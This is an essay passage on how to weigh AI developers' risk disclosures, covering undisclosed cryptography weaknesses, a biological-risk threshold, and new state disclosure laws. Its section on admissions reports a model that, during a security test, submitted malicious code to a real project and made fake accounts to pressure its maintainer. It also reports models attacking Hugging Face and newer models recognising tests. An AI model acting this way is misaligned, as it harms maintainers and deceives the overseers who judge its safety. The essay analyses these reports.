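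### Weaknesses that the companies would not describe

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects data on the internet. OpenAI says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which governments want everyone to adopt before quantum computers can break the old ones. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

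"Some of the cryptography that protects the internet" could mean a small weakness in one method or a serious one in several. A true but vague report like this helps a sender whose bias is unknown, because readers can assume the mildest or the most serious meaning, whichever fits their view of the companies. Rumours had already spread that AI had broken RSA, a method used in online finance. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, the common version.

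By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because anybody can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result only speeds up an attack that is still too slow to carry out, so experts had to examine the argument. A computer-checked proof helps, but a person must still make sure that it proves the right thing.

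On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, including a theoretical attack by quantum computers on two of the new standards. Outsiders assessed the attack within days. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw no real threat and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. A cryptographer at IBM said the attack would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number far beyond any realistic computer.

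Members of the public cannot do the same with the December findings. The main check again came from the NCSC. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the agency, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It also saw no immediate threat. The agency confirmed that the weaknesses exist but did not confirm how large they are. The NCSC wants organisations to upgrade their systems, which might bias it toward alarm. Its confirmation is more credible because it had just played down Anthropic's November papers, which it could easily have used to raise alarm.

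The US government's behavior provides some further evidence. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), an AFP story, cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend this research. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. If the report is right, an agency that employs many cryptographers took the findings seriously.

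It matters less that two rival companies made the announcement together. Two separate discoveries make an honest mistake less likely, but they do little to address the suspicion that AI companies gain from seeming powerful, because both companies would gain.

Both also promised to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They would have had to pay for most of this work eventually, so a company that was exaggerating could make the same promise and would only have to do the work sooner. Anyone who connects to a company's servers can see which method protects the connection, but outsiders can't check its internal systems. The promise is more informative about the reassuring half of the statement. If the companies thought "no immediate threat" meant that people could relax, they would have no reason to hurry.

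The companies could have made the claim easier to check. Their statement contains no hashes of the kind Anthropic published in April. A hash of each finding would have let readers confirm later what the companies knew in December, without revealing it to attackers now. A live demonstration, such as decrypting a message chosen by an outside cryptographer, would be stronger evidence. But that works only if the attack is fast enough to run, and it may not be if the weakness poses no immediate threat.

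### A threshold not crossed

In the examples so far, the companies were mostly warning people. In November, Anthropic made the reassuring judgement that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, which covers help with *novel* chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers help with weapons that people know how to make.

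Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed the line is some evidence against the theory that it always exaggerates, since a company that wanted to impress the world with its model's powers would have had a good opportunity to announce the opposite. But a company that wanted to sell the model without further restrictions would have reached the same judgement, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic understates this risk.

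It is also hard to check, because Anthropic writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. The April system card for Mythos Preview describes the kinds of tests such a judgement can be based on. Experts tried to get dangerous help out of the model, trials measured whether it improved people's virology protocols and plans for catastrophic attacks, and automated tests covered narrower skills. Outsiders can discuss the published results of such tests, but no score marks the point at which a model becomes able to help someone design a new pathogen, so deciding whether a model has reached it is a matter of opinion. In April Anthropic concluded, "with substantial uncertainty", that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released that model to everyone.

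In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model had not crossed the threshold, but he doubted that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

His agreement is reassuring, and readers can give it extra weight because they know from years of his other writing that he takes catastrophic risk from AI very seriously. But he ran no biology tests of his own, so he could notice if Anthropic had drawn a strange conclusion from its results, but not if it had left a result out.

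He doubted the tests rather than Anthropic's honesty, and that doubt can matter more. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests detect 80% of the models that have crossed it, a reassuring result lowers the chance to about 2%. If they detect only 30%, it lowers the chance only to about 7%. An honest company would publish the same reassurance in both cases. To find out which case applies, someone would have to try the tests on models known to be dangerous, and nobody has a set of such models for novel weapons.

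### Admitting that a model behaved badly

In July, during a test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The institute found no resulting harm. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

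Two things weaken this apparent statement against interest. First, the institute had run the test, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret and would have gained little by staying silent, as when two experts hold the same report. Second, a story about a cunning model can also serve as advertising.

It helps to look for details that impress nobody. In August OpenAI published a report on its models' attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it, so the attack itself was no secret. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI also admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack. That admission makes the company look careless rather than its models powerful, and it could be awkward in court. It is closer to a real statement against interest, because it is hard to name an audience that would like OpenAI more for it.

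Admissions about events that outsiders didn't know of are also more informative. In the April system card, Anthropic described problematic actions by early versions of Mythos Preview that it had been using internally. The company could probably have left them out. It called the model its "best-aligned" so far by nearly every measure, meaning the closest to behaving as intended, but warned that the model's rare failures could be "very concerning" because it was so capable. Anthropic added that its current methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems. A reader who suspects exaggeration can object that this last remark also implies that much more advanced systems are coming, but the specific incidents are harder to dismiss that way.

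For the July incident, readers have two accounts from parties with somewhat different interests. The institute had a reason to blame the model, because it had chosen to leave the internet connection on, while Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. Where the two agree that the model behaved badly, readers can be more confident that it did.

The institute also replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less and remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test, and a reader can't work out from the attack rate how much of each occurred. An understater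 would quote only the lower attack rate, while an overstater would quote only the remarks about testing.

In an NCSC statement on several such incidents, the agency's technology chief warned that detecting bad conduct after the fact would not be enough and called for oversight while the models are running.

### What the new state laws do to silence

All four disclosures were at least partly voluntary. Three American states now require some disclosure from large developers, which gives silence a price.

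California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a *safety framework*, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028.

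An incident is evidence of high risk, so the duty to report incidents penalizes hiding only that kind of evidence. No state requires a company to report that it tried hard to make its model do something dangerous and failed. A company that wanted to seem dangerous could therefore report its incidents and withhold its reassuring results. The duty would be the right design if outsiders knew that developers only ever understate risk. They don't know this, and the duty does not address developers who overstate it.

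One provision of SB 53 applies whether a developer invents a danger or denies one. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But the ban mostly covers what companies say. If a company ran a trial, found that its model gave no useful help, and never mentioned the trial, it would not obviously have misled anyone unless it later claimed that the model did help.

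Independent audits might do more, because an auditor who can read a company's test records will see the dull results as well as the frightening ones. Whether the public learns about both depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only has to check that a company followed its own framework could approve one that followed it carefully but publicised only half of what it found.

The definition of an incident also leaves gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it is aimed at the developer's own controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The fake accounts in the British test and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so they probably would not have qualified under the loss-of-control rule. The absence of a reported incident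 is therefore not evidence that a company's models behaved well all year. Incident reports in California also go to a state agency and are exempt from public records requests, so most outsiders would not see individual reports anyway.

The fines are small for the largest companies. Anthropic's annual revenue was reported in August as $65 billion, so $1 million is about eight minutes of its sales. For a company just above New York's revenue limit, it is less than a day's sales. The main deterrent is probably the damage to a company's reputation if someone discovers that it hid an incident, and that depends on the chance of discovery. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore deter concealment more than raising the fine would. This protection mainly covers employees who report a danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who thinks the company is exaggerating has less protection, unless the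 exaggeration violates the ban on false statements.

### When disclosure does harm

The laws can't require disclosure of everything, because some disclosures cause harm. Test results can reveal trade secrets, and an admission can become evidence in a lawsuit. The most important harm in these four cases is misuse. If Anthropic had published every flaw that Mythos found, criminals could have used the list before anyone fixed the software.

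Even careful disclosure can burden the people it is meant to help. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

The earlier models assume that showing a report is equally burdensome whatever it contains. But the most dangerous findings are also the most open to misuse if published, which changes what the official should infer from silence. In the example with single-minded experts, where both kinds are equally likely, the official sets a rule of 0.50 after silence. If nobody may publish a result above 0.9 because it would help attackers, the overstaters who would have shown such results join the silent experts, and the official should set the rule at 0.54. The shift is small because such results are rare in this example. In a field where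 a larger share of findings is too dangerous to publish, silence would be a sign of greater danger.

A company that overstates risk can also claim that a trivial finding is too dangerous to publish, which is what an honest company would have to say about a serious one. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. That is sensible, but readers still can't tell whether the missing passage would have raised or lowered their estimate of the risk.

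One solution for some findings is to show them to an agency that can keep them confidential. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute both played this role in 2026. The public then has to trust the agency, but the agency at least does not sell AI models.

### Where the models fit badly

Unlike the solvent's danger, which had a single level, an AI system's danger has several dimensions. Mythos Preview made a large advance in exploiting flaws and perhaps a small one in finding them. Anthropic judged that it behaved better than any earlier model, but that the overall risk from misaligned behaviour was "very low, but higher than for previous models", because a more capable system can do more harm when it misbehaves. Someone who asks whether Anthropic overstated the danger of Mythos would therefore need to say which danger they mean. Having several dimensions also means that a company can describe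 each one it mentions accurately and still mislead people by its choice of which to mention.

The models also assume the sender has perfect knowledge, while developers are often guessing. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute, which has no products to sell, has had trouble too. In November 2025 it estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend. If a developer had published the November estimate, critics might have accused it of playing the risk down.

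Lastly, the official in the models makes a single decision, while AI developers speak to several audiences at once. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince investors that business is growing fast while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that it would release the model broadly but limit those abilities to trusted testers at first. Investors could find evidence of a capable product in that announcement, and governments could find evidence of caution.

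A sender can issue messages that seem to conflict without meaning to mislead. In the week of the cryptography findings, the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports, it joined two other agencies in stating that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* thought the two statements were "answering different questions". Most people want to know whether their messages are safe today, but an agency that guards secrets for decades has to worry about an adversary who copies encrypted data now and decrypts it later. A reader who saw only the warning could have concluded that the NSA tends to overstate risks, while one who saw only the joint statement could have concluded that it tends to understate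 them.
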